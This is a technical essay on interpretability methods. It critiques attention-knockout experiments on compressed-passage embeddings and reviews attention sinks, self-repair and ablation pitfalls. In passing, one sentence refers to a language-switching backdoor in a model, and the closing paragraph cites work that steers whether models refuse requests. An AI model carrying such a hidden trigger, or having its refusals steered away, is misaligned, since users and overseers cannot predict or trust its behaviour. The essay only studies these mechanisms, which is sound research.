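In their conference slides, Tarasov and colleagues claim that the early layers drive the collapse "across all model families", but they ran the knockouts on only three of the four families in their main experiments, leaving out Gemma. With Gemma-3-4B, progressive cramming never perfectly reconstructed a HellaSwag passage, and the original method did so for only 5.86% of the questions, so there would have been few questions to test.

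### How much attention the vector draws

Tarasov and colleagues compared the knockout results with the attention mass on the embedding at each layer. For an input of $s$ positions, they define it as

$$m_\ell(s) = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{q=1}^{s-1} A_\ell(q,0)$$

where $A_\ell(q,0)$ is the weight that position $q$ gives to position 0 in layer $\ell$, averaged over heads. The sum leaves out the weight that position 0 gives to itself.

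Tarasov and colleagues say the embedding drew 20–60% of the attention in intermediate layers, but in their knockout analysis they say the layers with the most attention mass are late in the network. Both descriptions could be right if attention to the embedding stays high from the middle of the network onwards. Either way, the reverse cut removes the late reads before the middle ones, and HellaSwag accuracy stayed low after most of these reads were gone.

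These percentages are not unusual for the first position in an input. In three of these models, the embedding drew less attention, averaged over layers, than an ordinary start token does.

| Model | Compression embedding | Ordinary start token, no embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1% | 70.6% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 49.9% | 56.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 37.4% | 24.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.0% | 61.2% |

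Tarasov and colleagues' knockout results led them to call the high attention mass a symptom of cramming, not the cause of the harm. In a summary for general readers, they nevertheless write that the embedding "mostly hijacks" the model's attention, which doesn't fit those results. Gemma-3-4B also failed completely on MMLU when the whole prompt was compressed, although its compression embeddings drew only 8% of the attention on average.

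### What the forward and reverse curves establish

The forward curve shows that the later reads do no measurable harm once the early ones are gone. The reverse curve shows that the early reads do most or all of the harm without the later ones. Together, they support the claim that the early reads are necessary and sufficient for the drop in HellaSwag accuracy.

Blocking attention to the embedding in one early layer at a time hardly raised accuracy, so no single early layer seems to account for the harm. Several early layers may each contribute part of it, or one may be able to replace another. The experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by blocking attention to the embedding in pairs of early layers and checking whether accuracy rises by more than the sum of the two single-layer gains.

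By contrast, cutting just one early layer badly damages reconstruction. That layer doesn't necessarily carry most of the passage. Many of the correct tokens may be only slightly more probable than the alternatives, so a small disturbance could make the model choose different ones. An early disturbance also passes through more layers than a late one.

Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the early computations are essential for reconstruction but disrupt the model's normal use of the passage. Their results fit this conclusion but don't show that the two effects are inseparable. Each cut removed the reads in every head of a layer, and some heads might support reconstruction while others cause the harm. Cutting heads separately in the early layers could show whether some cuts restore accuracy without destroying reconstruction.

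### Where the damage happens after the read

The curves show which reads matter, but not where in the model the damage occurs. The early reads might disturb the first few layers so much that the model never builds a normal representation of the passage. Or they might leave information in the text's residual streams that does no harm until a late layer uses it to predict the next token. Either explanation would produce the same forward and reverse curves. The second would resemble the language-switching backdoor, in which an early read had most of its visible effect in the last layer.

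It would also help to know which tokens must attend to the embedding for the harm to occur. The model may misrepresent the passage if the passage's tokens attend to it, while the embedding may directly disturb the predictions that determine the score if the ending's tokens do. Tarasov and colleagues describe masking the attention scores that target position 0, but they don't say which query positions the mask covered or report separate results for the passage and the ending. Two further runs could separate these routes, one blocking only the passage's tokens from attending to the embedding and the other blocking only the ending's tokens.

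The start token is another possible route. Tarasov and colleagues don't say where it sits in the knockout runs, but their other experiments suggest that it comes directly after the embedding. In one variant of the original method, they leave the start token out of the training loss, which implies that it is normally the first token the model has to predict from the embedding. In that position, it could attend to the embedding in the early layers and pass information to the text in any later layer. This relay would be effective if the start token still receives much of the attention after moving to position 1.

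The two positions seem to interact in Llama-3.1-8B. In a smaller set of runs, removing the start token raised the number of tokens one embedding could hold from 1,064 to 1,412 and lowered the embedding's average attention mass from 38% to 19%. Removing it made little difference to either number in Pythia-1.4B or SmolLM2-1.7B. A knockout that blocks only the start token from reading the embedding would show whether the harm passes through the start token. Tarasov and colleagues have released their code, so researchers can check the position of the start token and the rows of the mask before running this knockout.

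### Missing controls

Tarasov and colleagues report no knockout on a random vector or on an embedding optimised for a different passage. They use a random vector only in the MMLU test, and don't say how they drew it or whether they matched its norm to that of the optimised embeddings. Readers therefore can't subtract the effect of knockout on a random vector from its effect on the compression embedding.

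This omission matters less for the forward curve. If blocking the early reads did damage of its own, accuracy would tend to stay below the baseline, and it didn't. The omission matters more for the reverse curve, because the conclusion depends on accuracy staying flat. Blocking the late reads might undo five points of harm and also do five points of damage, and the curve would still be flat. Such damage is plausible because the embedding draws the most attention in the late layers, so renormalisation changes the remaining weights most there. Making the reverse cut with a random vector would help measure the damage, provided the random vector draws a similar amount of attention.

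The scoring method could also make the early layers look more important than they are. A cut that destroys reconstruction raises the passage's negative log-likelihood, $C$, back towards its normal value. If the score includes the passage, this reverses part of the drop even if the model predicts the endings no better. The comparison on SmolLM2-1.7B suggests this effect might account for about 3 of the 16 points lost on HellaSwag. That is too little to explain a full return to baseline, but scoring only the endings would remove the problem.

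The results also don't show whether the harm depends on the embedding matching the passage that follows it, because no run used an embedding for a different passage.

### Evidence from shorter models and other embeddings

Other experiments by Tarasov and colleagues bear on whether early reads can carry so much. They kept only a model's first few layers, trained the shortened model briefly to repair the damage, and then crammed passages into it. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce 97 tokens from one vector with only its first layer and 400 with its first four. In the one-layer model, every read happens at layer 0, so reads at a single layer can extract a fair amount of text.

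This doesn't show that the full model uses its early layers in the same way. A model shortened to only its last layer still reproduced 56 tokens, and one with the last four layers reproduced 330. The last layers can therefore also read a compressed passage, at least after retraining. In the full model, the early layers may matter only because they process the embedding first.

A more direct test would use embeddings that disturb the early layers less. Tarasov and colleagues trained some by penalizing the change the embedding caused in the text's hidden states in the first few layers. With the penalty on four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, one vector held 1,795 tokens on average, up from 1,438 without it, so a smaller early disturbance doesn't have to reduce capacity.

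They also tested whether such embeddings help the model continue a passage better. They compressed the first 32 tokens of each of 16 book passages into an embedding for SmolLM2-1.7B, with the penalty on five layers, and let the model continue from the embedding alone. A second language model rated 10 of the 16 continuations coherent, compared with 8 for ordinary compression embeddings. The two-passage difference is too small to be reliable, and they report no HellaSwag accuracy for these embeddings.

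If the early reads cause the harm by disturbing the text's early hidden states, embeddings trained with the penalty should lower HellaSwag accuracy less than ordinary ones. Tarasov and colleagues also observed that the penalty often shifts the attention on the embedding towards deeper layers. Repeating the knockouts on these embeddings would show whether the harmful reads also move to deeper layers.

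## Why attention weights do not show the causal path

The compression embedding received the most attention in late layers, but its harm came from attention to it in early layers. Mismatches like this are common. Attention weights are easy to record because the model computes them anyway, but large weights do not reliably show where information flows. A weight is only one factor in what a head adds to the residual stream, and later layers determine whether that addition changes the output.

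### From a weight to an effect

Position $j$ contributes $A_{ij} v_j$, its attention weight times its value vector, to a head's output at position $i$, so a large weight on a short value vector can add less than a small weight on a long one. For example, if a head reads from one position with value $(0.1, 0)$ and another with value $(0, 3)$, the first contributes a shorter vector unless its weight is at least 30 times the second's.

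| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Length of the value vector | 0.1 | 3 |
| Length of the contribution | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Change in output from zeroing the weight after the softmax | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Change in output from cutting the score | 2.70 | 0.30 |

A has nine times the weight of B but contributes less than a third as much to the output. Cutting A's score still changes the output by 2.70, because B's weight then rises from 0.1 to 1 and its contribution from 0.30 to 3. A's large weight does predict a large change from the cut, but nearly all of that change is extra content from B.

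The formula for a score cut implies that the change depends as much on how far the cut position's value lies from the renormalised average of the other positions' values as on the cut position's attention weight.

Even a large change in one head's output may not affect the prediction. The output matrix can shrink the vector, another head can add its opposite, or later layers may not use it. If a head in the last layer adds a vector at right angles to the direction that separates two candidate answers, then apart from the effect of the final normalisation, the gap between their logits stays the same however long the vector is.

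Small weights can matter for several reasons. The value vector may be long, as with B, or a hundred text positions may each take in a little of the same content. Averaging over heads can hide a head that attends strongly to a position. If one head out of 32 puts 90% of its weight on a position and the others put none there, the layer's average is only 2.8%. Information read in an early layer also has more layers left in which to spread. In the multiple-choice model that Khan and colleagues studied, the question drew more than twice as much attention as an option's own name, yet only blocking attention to the name had a large effect.

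### How the first position becomes a sink

Attention sinks are the most common reason a token receives a large attention weight but contributes little content. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports that in all but the two lowest layers, the last token of a 4,096-token sequence gave a large share of its attention to the first token, often more than half. These shares are averages over 256 sequences. Uniform attention would give the first token about 0.02%.

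Under the causal mask, every later position can attend to the first position, which can attend only to itself. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) argues that this makes the first position a natural anchor for the sequence.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) explains how this position can get so much weight and contribute so little. The first token's hidden state is very long, but its keys and values are much shorter than those of other tokens. A short key can still score highly because the score depends on its angle to the query:

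$$q \cdot k = \lVert q \rVert \, \lVert k \rVert \cos\theta$$

Suppose a query has length 20 in a head of dimension 64, so the model divides its dot product with each key by 8. A sink key of length 4 with a cosine of 0.9 to the query scores 9, while a text key of length 10 with a cosine of 0.1 scores 2.5. Against 200 such text keys, the sink receives 77% of the attention weight. The paper describes the sink's key as a bias because it points in nearly the same direction as most queries and so adds a nearly constant amount to the score.

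Researchers have proposed several purposes for sinks. One account, included in an overview in *BOS Summary* (2026), is that a sink works as a "no-op" (an operation that does nothing). A head's softmax weights must sum to one even when the head has nothing useful to add, but it can write almost nothing by putting most of its weight on a position with a short value vector. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks help models avoid over-mixing. Each attention layer averages information across positions, and too much averaging makes the positions' vectors hard to tell apart. A head that puts 90% of its weight on a sink with a short value vector mixes in only a tenth as much of the text as it would otherwise.

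These two accounts are compatible, since a head that does nothing also mixes nothing. *BOS Summary* also cites recent work arguing for a third account, in which the sink holds structured, global information that shapes the model's output. This is harder to reconcile with the other two, but a short value vector doesn't rule it out, because many heads read the sink and later layers can amplify a small signal. If the third account is right, cutting a sink removes some content as well as a place to put spare weight.

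Losing a sink first became a practical problem in long conversations. To save memory, a program can keep only the keys and values of the most recent tokens, so it eventually deletes those of the first token. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* reports that removing the initial tokens has a huge impact on performance, even though they may be thousands of tokens away from the current word. The paper attributes this to the softmax, whose denominator loses one of its largest terms. In the two-position example, the head writes a vector of length 0.31 with A present and one of length 3 without it. A head that added almost nothing now adds a large amount of text content that the later layers were not trained to receive. The paper's solution is to keep the first few tokens in the cache along with the recent ones.

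### What a cut removes when the vector comes first

An embedding inserted at position 0 takes the position where the model usually has its attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* notes that the sink need not be a special beginning-of-text token, so the inserted embedding may become the sink. Blocking attention to it would then remove the sink as well as the information the embedding carries.

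The compression embeddings for Gemma-3-4B received far less attention than an ordinary start token does, so position alone doesn't guarantee that a vector acts as an attention sink. This has to be checked for each model, preferably layer by layer.

Losing a sink should normally harm a model, so it is a poor explanation for the recovery in HellaSwag accuracy that Tarasov and colleagues found when they cut the early reads. It could better explain the drop in reconstruction under the same cuts, because a model that has lost its sink might predict the passage badly even if it no longer needed the embedding's content. The 2023 measurements make this explanation less likely for the two lowest layers, where the first token drew little attention, but not for layers 3 to 8, which may also count as early in a 32-layer model.

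An experimenter could avoid much of the problem by leaving the ordinary start token at position 0 and optimising the embedding for position 1. Blocking attention to the embedding would then leave the usual attention sink in place. The embedding's residual stream would include any information attention copies from the start token, but that token's keys and values are the same for every text, so this should not confound comparisons between passages.

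A shift in attention towards the inserted vector is also easy to misread when the input has a sink elsewhere. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its weight to the sink and 0.2 to the text, and a new key then receives half of the total. The softmax halves both existing weights, to 0.4 for the sink and 0.1 for the text. Four fifths of the new key's weight therefore comes from the sink, but only because the sink started with more weight. We would expect any vector with a high-scoring key, whatever its content, to produce a plot in which attention moves from the start token to the inserted vector.

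### The debate over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They used recurrent networks with a single attention layer on tasks such as text classification. The weights correlated poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as gradients, which show how sensitive the output is to a small change in the input. Jain and Wallace could also often find very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged.

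The second result is less surprising given that a head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors. If two positions have similar value vectors, moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the sum. Such similarity is likely in recurrent networks, because the vector at each word already includes information from neighbouring words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative attention weights separately for each example, whereas a real model must produce all its attention weights from one set of parameters. They therefore trained whole models to make nearly the same predictions with different attention. This was harder than finding alternatives for each example, and the resulting weights were less useful than the original ones for guiding a simpler model. On some datasets, uniform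 attention worked about as well as learned attention, so there was little for the learned weights to explain. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that an explanation can be meaningful even if another is possible, and that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what a researcher means by the word.

When tracing an inserted embedding, an explanation has to predict what happens when the experimenter blocks a read. Serrano and Smith (2019) came close to testing whether attention weights can do this. According to *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), Serrano and Smith found that attention weights had some power to predict the effect of zeroing a weight, but that gradients predicted it better. A researcher who relied on attention weights alone would therefore often be wrong.

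Kobayashi and colleagues proposed a simple correction in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). They measured the length of the vector that each position contributes,

$$\lVert A_{ij} W_O v_j \rVert$$

where $W_O$ is the part of the output matrix that belongs to the head. In BERT, an earlier transformer that reads text in both directions, many heads put large weights on the separator token [SEP]. The norm-based measure reversed that impression, because the vectors that those heads took from [SEP] were short.

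In the two-position example, this measure correctly ranks B above A as a source of content. It matches the effect of zeroing a weight after the softmax, but it doesn't include the renormalisation that follows a score cut. That renormalisation made A the more disruptive position to remove. The measure also covers only the head's output, so it doesn't show whether later layers ignore or cancel the vector.

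### Learning how much each head's weights count

Cohen-Wang and colleagues take a different approach and use knockouts to find out which attention weights are informative. Their method, AT2, estimates how much each part of a prompt influenced a model's response. It gives every source $s$, which may be a token or a sentence, the score

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \bar{A}_{\ell h}(s)$$

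where $\bar{A}_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the source, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the tokens of the response. The coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ expresses how far that head's attention predicts influence. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 heads in each of 32 layers, there are 1,024 coefficients to learn.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues repeatedly removed a random subset of the sources, half of them on average, and recorded the probability of the original response. They removed a source by masking its tokens in every layer and head, which is an attention knockout over the whole model. They then adjusted the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining sources and the logits of those probabilities. Training on 2,000 examples with 32 removals each takes roughly 64,000 forward passes.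 After that, scoring a new response requires no knockouts.

Two tests compared AT2 with plain averaging over all heads and with a more compute-heavy method that runs at least 32 new ablations for every example. One test removed the five highest-scoring sources and measured how much less likely the response became. The other checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 performed about as well as the compute-heavy method, even with Phi-3.5-mini, for which average attention did quite poorly. The attention weights contained the necessary information for both AT2 and averaging, but averaging weighted every head equally, including those whose attention had little to do with the response.

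A head can have a large coefficient without carrying the information. If two heads usually attend to the same tokens and only one affects the output, a regression can assign the large coefficient to either. Coefficients learned from ordinary text may also fail for an inserted embedding, because its keys and values can be unlike those of any word. Because AT2 learns from cuts to every layer at once, its scores estimate a source's total influence but don't show at which layers attention to it matters. For a single inserted vector, running the actual cuts at each layer takes so little compute that there is little benefit in predicting their effects. AT2 would be more useful for choosing which heads to test first.

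### When attention and effect come apart

Three recent studies show different ways an attention pattern can mislead. The first concerns steering vectors, which experimenters add to the residual stream partway through the model and which raise the same question about attention as inserted embeddings. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) added vectors for concepts such as "bread" to the open model Gemma3-27B and asked it whether it detected an injected thought. Across 500 concepts, it answered yes in 38% of trials on average, and never in control trials without an injection. The rate of yes answers varied by concept, from never to almost always.

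As the injection strength increased, attention from the last position of the prompt moved away from the start token and towards the tokens that held the added vector. The shift lasted for several layers. It was similar for the 20 concepts that the model reported most often and the 20 that it reported least often, so increased attention to the injected tokens can't by itself explain why the model reports one concept and not another. Much of the movement away from the start token may also result from the softmax arithmetic described above.

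Macar and colleagues then replaced the output of one attention or MLP sublayer at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing any single attention sublayer hardly changed how often the model reported an injection, whereas replacing the MLP in layer 45 lowered the rate from 39.0% to 24.2%. Attention could still play a part, since several attention layers may carry the same signal and compensate when one is replaced. The attention plots also average over heads, so they could hide a single head that treats the two groups of concepts differently.

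Even per-head attention scores depend heavily on how they are defined. In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) played recordings of six consecutive speakers to three audio language models and asked for a description of what one of them said. He ranked the models' heads by mass and by selectivity. Mass is the share of a head's total attention that falls on the speaker in question. Selectivity is the share of the head's attention to all six speakers that falls on that speaker.

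One head might give 0.15 of its weight to each speaker whatever the question, while another gives 0.05 to the right speaker and 0.002 to each of the others. The first head has the higher mass on the right speaker, but its selectivity is 0.17, compared with 0.83 for the second. Only the second head's attention depends on the question.

Das tested the top 100 heads from each ranking by steering. He raised their attention scores for a chosen speaker, lowered them for the other five, and checked whether the model then described the chosen speaker.

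| Model | Heads in both top hundreds | Success with mass-ranked heads | Success with selectivity-ranked heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 69 | 64.7% | 98.3% |
| SALMONN | 37 | 80.7% | 90.7% |
| Ultravox | 4 | 1.7% | 99.0% |

The result for Ultravox is hard to interpret. Its mass-ranked heads lie around layer 6 on average, while its selectivity-ranked heads lie around layer 23, and Das ran no control with random heads from the earlier layers. The failure could therefore come from the depth of the heads rather than the way he ranked them. In the other two models, and in three further tests with images, mass-ranked heads steered better than a random set, although only slightly above chance in one of the image tests. Attention mass therefore gives some information about which heads are useful, but it is a weak guide.

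The selectivity ranking isn't a list of causal heads either. Both rankings come from attention weights. Steering shows what a model does when someone forces its attention, which may differ from how it normally answers. The steering was also less precise than its success rates suggest. In Ultravox, at a strength where the effect had levelled off, only 17% of the attention the chosen speaker gained came from the other speakers, while 41% came from the sink and the rest from the prompt text.

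Das also tried the norm-based correction on Ultravox, weighting attention by the length of each head's output vector. This raised the success rate of the mass-ranked heads from 1.7% to 20.3%, so short value vectors account for part of the failure, but most of the gap to the selectivity-ranked heads remained.

An attention pattern can even predict a behaviour that it works against. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers of one to three layers to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted all the training data, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and the other requiring proper nesting. They then tested which rule each model had learned using strings such as "))((", which satisfy only the first rule.

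Li and colleagues looked for heads whose attention from the last position separated the places where a string broke the nesting rule from those where it didn't. Models with heads that showed this pattern on ordinary strings usually went on to apply the nesting rule to the new ones. To test whether the heads carry out the rule, they made all attention uniform, which removes the pattern.

The effect of making attention uniform depended on the type of head. Models with heads that always favoured the places that broke the rule became less accurate on the new strings. Accuracy rose in models whose heads favoured whichever places matched the status of the last token, even though these heads were equally good predictors of the nesting rule. Li and colleagues found the same contrast when they changed one head at a time, so it doesn't seem to come from disturbing the whole model. They suspect that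 the second type of head is a side effect of learning the rule, or that it malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

The effect of removing attention patterns also depended on the test data. On ordinary strings, uniform attention lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and this effect correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on the new strings. The study used tiny models and artificial tasks, so it can't show how often large language models contain such heads. It is still a reason to test a suspected path for an inserted embedding on the kind of input where the embedding causes harm, even when the attention pattern looks clear and a cut on ordinary text has no effect.

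## When the cut itself misleads, and how to check

A knockout is stronger evidence than an attention plot because it changes the model and measures the effect, but its result can still mislead. The information may have left the inserted position before the cut, other parts of the model may compensate for the blocked attention, or the cut itself may disrupt the model. Even a trace that finds the right layers doesn't show whether the embedding acted through its content or by changing where the text tokens attend. Checking for each of these problems requires a different second intervention.

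### Information that left before the cut

A relay can make an inserted vector look unimportant, because a cut made too late, or at too few positions, leaves the answer unchanged.

One check is to control which positions can start a relay. If the start token may be relaying the harm, the experimenter can block only that token's reads of the embedding, or block every other token's reads of it at all layers. Any harm that remains when the other tokens are blocked must have passed through the start token. Both runs are worth doing because, if the harm can take either route, blocking only one leaves the harm in place.

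Cutting the second half of a relay is harder, since the intermediate tokens usually carry content that the task needs. On HellaSwag, the ending's tokens have to read the passage, and blocking those edges would lower accuracy with or without a relay. Path patching avoids this by replacing only the information that travels along one route:

1. Run the model without the vector, keeping the same position numbers, and store the keys and values of every token before the ending.
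2. Run it again with the vector. Let the earlier tokens read the vector as usual, but give the ending's tokens the stored keys and values in place of the disturbed ones.
3. Leave the ending's direct reads of the vector open. Any harm that remains comes from those direct reads.

To test the relay alone, the experimenter blocks the ending from attending directly to the vector but lets it attend to the passage the vector has disturbed. Suppose the baseline accuracy is 60 and the vector lowers it to 40. If accuracy is 57 with only the direct route open and 43 with only the relay open, the separate losses of 3 and 17 points add up to the full 20, and most of the harm comes through the relay. If accuracy were 45 in both runs, the separate losses would total 30 points, more than the full loss of 20, so the two routes would partly duplicate each other.

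Testing every route separately isn't practical. In a 32-layer model, each intermediate position allows 496 routes, because information can arrive in one layer and leave in any later one. Experimenters therefore have to group positions and layers.

An intermediate component can also hide a real path. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Anna gave a book to", and two heads in layer 9 copy the right name to the output. Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal from these heads in steps and measured the contribution of each later head. For one head in layer 11, the contribution fell and then rose, which made its link to the copying heads look weak. This head received the signal largely through a head in layer 10. When they controlled the layer 10 head's output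 too, the layer 11 head's response became almost a straight line and nearly four times as steep.

### Backup routes and self-repair

In self-repair, later components change in a way that offsets the removal of an earlier one, so removing a component can have little or no effect even when other measures show that it is important. Kevin Wang and colleagues reported this in 2022 for the same name-copying task. When they removed the heads that copy the name, "backup" heads did part of the copying instead.

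McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, then found it in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. They compared two measures of each layer's importance on factual statements. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the predicted token. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though we would expect it to be at least as large because later layers lose an input as well.

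In one example, McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed more to the answer than before. Several later MLPs, which normally suppress the predicted token, also suppressed it less. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the name "Hydra" is a slight exaggeration, because the compensation was only partial on average. The finding was surprising because the model was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious explanation for the backups.

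Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in single heads and on ordinary text. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

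Many heads in Pythia-1B, tested over a million tokens of its training data, showed some self-repair, meaning that later components compensated when the head was removed. Heads in other model families did too. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. For the same head, later components sometimes made up for almost none of its contribution and sometimes for more than all of it, in which case removing the head improved the prediction.

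Some of this repair doesn't involve a backup at all. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the final residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything else in the stream counts for more. For a head in the last layer of a parallel model, where nothing else comes after the head, the change is

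$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If the logit is 12, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, then removing the head changes the logit by $0.24 - 0.51 = -0.27$. The 2% change in length offsets nearly half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair.

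The usual way to check for a backup is to remove several components together. Kadem and Zheng point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) that if two components do the same job, removing either one alone has little effect, while removing both has a large one. The small effects that Tarasov and colleagues found for single late layers are therefore weak evidence, because reads in other layers could have compensated. Their reverse cut is better evidence, because no later layer can read the embedding and compensate.

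Components that don't read the embedding could still compensate for the cut. To measure this, an experimenter can store the outputs of all later components in the uncut run and hold them at those values during the cut. Comparing the result with that of an ordinary cut shows how much the later components changed the outcome. Rushing and Nanda used this method to isolate the contribution of normalisation. It works much better for late reads than for early ones, because an early read acts mostly through later components, and freezing them removes that effect too.

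### Do later components respond to the damage?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that later components were already counteracting the signal before anyone removed it. When the signal weakens, these components counteract it less, and the output looks as if the model had repaired itself. On this account, they do not respond to the loss by starting to make up for it, as the word "repair" suggests.

They tested this with true and false statements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the asserted fact and had the opposite truth value. In every model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, Ahmad and colleagues set them to a series of values, which they describe by a dose $\lambda$. The neuron has its normal value at $\lambda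 = 1$, its partner's value at $\lambda = -1$, and the midpoint, which carries no signal about truth, at $\lambda = 0$. They then measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the correct verdict and fitted a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

They call a component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ a counterweight. For one such neuron in Gemma, the fit for true statements gives a contribution of −1.06 at the normal dose, −0.33 with the signal removed and +0.40 with the signal reversed. The neuron opposes the verdict at the normal dose and opposes it less as the signal fades. Someone who tested only the first two conditions would see its contribution rise by 0.73 and might wrongly conclude that it was compensating for the missing signal.

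Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. This is evidence against the idea that a component does nothing until the signal falls below some level and then switches on. The response may not be exactly linear, though, since a curve through the same three points predicted the intermediate doses better. Every component in these models computes a fixed function of its input, so the dispute is about the shape of that function.

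The evidence is narrow. The main study used one task and measured one answer token, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the components because their output weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth and falsehood. They also ran a smaller test on the name-copying task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten later heads followed the law, all as counterweights. One head's slope was seven times the next largest. Neither test covered longer generated text.

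They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they audited, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, but replacing a signal with its opposite doesn't have to.

Whichever account is right, a weak effect after a cut doesn't prove the read was unimportant. But if compensation grows gradually with the size of the intervention, a series of partial cuts can reveal more than one complete cut.

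### States the model never meets in normal use

A cut can produce activations unlike any that the later layers received in training, and these layers may then fail for reasons unrelated to the vector's content. Typically, the cut then lowers accuracy even when the vector is harmless, so a check needs to include the same cut on random vectors.

The dose scale shows how far a standard ablation can go beyond normal conditions. Setting a component to the value $v$ gives

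$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of its values on the two statements and $\Delta$ is the partner's value minus its own. Suppose a neuron has the value 4 on a true statement and 2 on the false partner, so that $m = 3$ and $\Delta = -2$. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −3. This doesn't remove the signal about truth but reverses it and makes it three times as strong. Ahmad and colleagues found that responses no longer followed their straight lines at doses beyond −1.

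Two common remedies are to replace a component's output with its average over many inputs, or with its output on another input, called resampling. Averaging lowers the risk of unusual activations, as Kadem and Zheng note, but doesn't remove it. For one of the two name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, the average fell outside the normal range of doses for 40% of sentence pairs, compared with 8% for the other head. A resampled output is realistic by itself but may not fit the rest of the input. Results also vary with the prompt chosen, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 alternative prompts.

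Rushing and Nanda compared all three methods on a head in Pythia-160M, using the tokens where it had the largest direct effect. The final normalisation factor shrank for 100% of these tokens when they zeroed the head's output, for 98.75% when they replaced it with the average and for 90.66% when they resampled it. For another head, zeroing the output sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had supported that token. They add that zeroing isn't always so extreme.

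For an inserted embedding at position 0, resampling is easy because the keys and values there depend only on the vector. The experimenter runs the model once on a donor vector and stores its keys and values. At the chosen layers, the text tokens then attend to the donor's keys and values instead of the embedding's. They can still attend to position 0, so the intervention doesn't remove a possible attention sink. The choice of donor matters because another compression embedding may do the same harm, while a random vector may not.

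A graded cut subtracts a finite amount $\beta$ from the attention score in place of minus infinity. A weight of $a$ then becomes

$$a' = \frac{a\,e^{-\beta}}{1 - a + a\,e^{-\beta}}$$

A weight of 0.6 falls to 0.36 when $\beta$ is 1, to 0.17 when it is 2, and to 0.03 when it is 4. If accuracy recovers steadily as the weight falls, the recovery is unlikely to be an artifact of cutting attention completely. A sudden change near zero weight is more suspicious, although a real mechanism can also have a threshold.

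These precautions matter more for reverse cuts than for forward ones, because a reverse cut starts with streams that the vector has already disturbed and then removes a key that may have received much of the attention.

### Message or diversion

An inserted vector can affect the text tokens through its own content and by changing how much they read from other positions. Comparing a score cut with zeroing the weight after the softmax helps separate these two effects at the layer of the cut. But once the vector has altered the text tokens' queries and keys, they may also attend to one another differently in later layers, even where nothing reads the vector.

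Freezing the attention pattern tests whether the inserted vector lowers accuracy by changing how attention is divided among the text tokens. The experimenter stores the attention weights from a run without the vector and imposes them on a run with it. The stored pattern has no weight for the vector, so a sensible choice is to keep the vector's weight from the run that includes it and divide the rest among the text tokens in their original proportions. If two tokens have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 without the vector, and adding it gives 0.5 to the vector and 0.1 and 0.4 to the tokens, the frozen weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If accuracy recovers, the changed attention among the text tokens caused the drop. If accuracy stays low, the cause is more likely to be the vector's content or the attention it takes from the text as a whole.

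Recent results on steering vectors seem to conflict on how much attention patterns matter. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered whether models refuse requests. Freezing all attention scores at their unsteered values reduced the effect by only 8.83%, averaged over three models.

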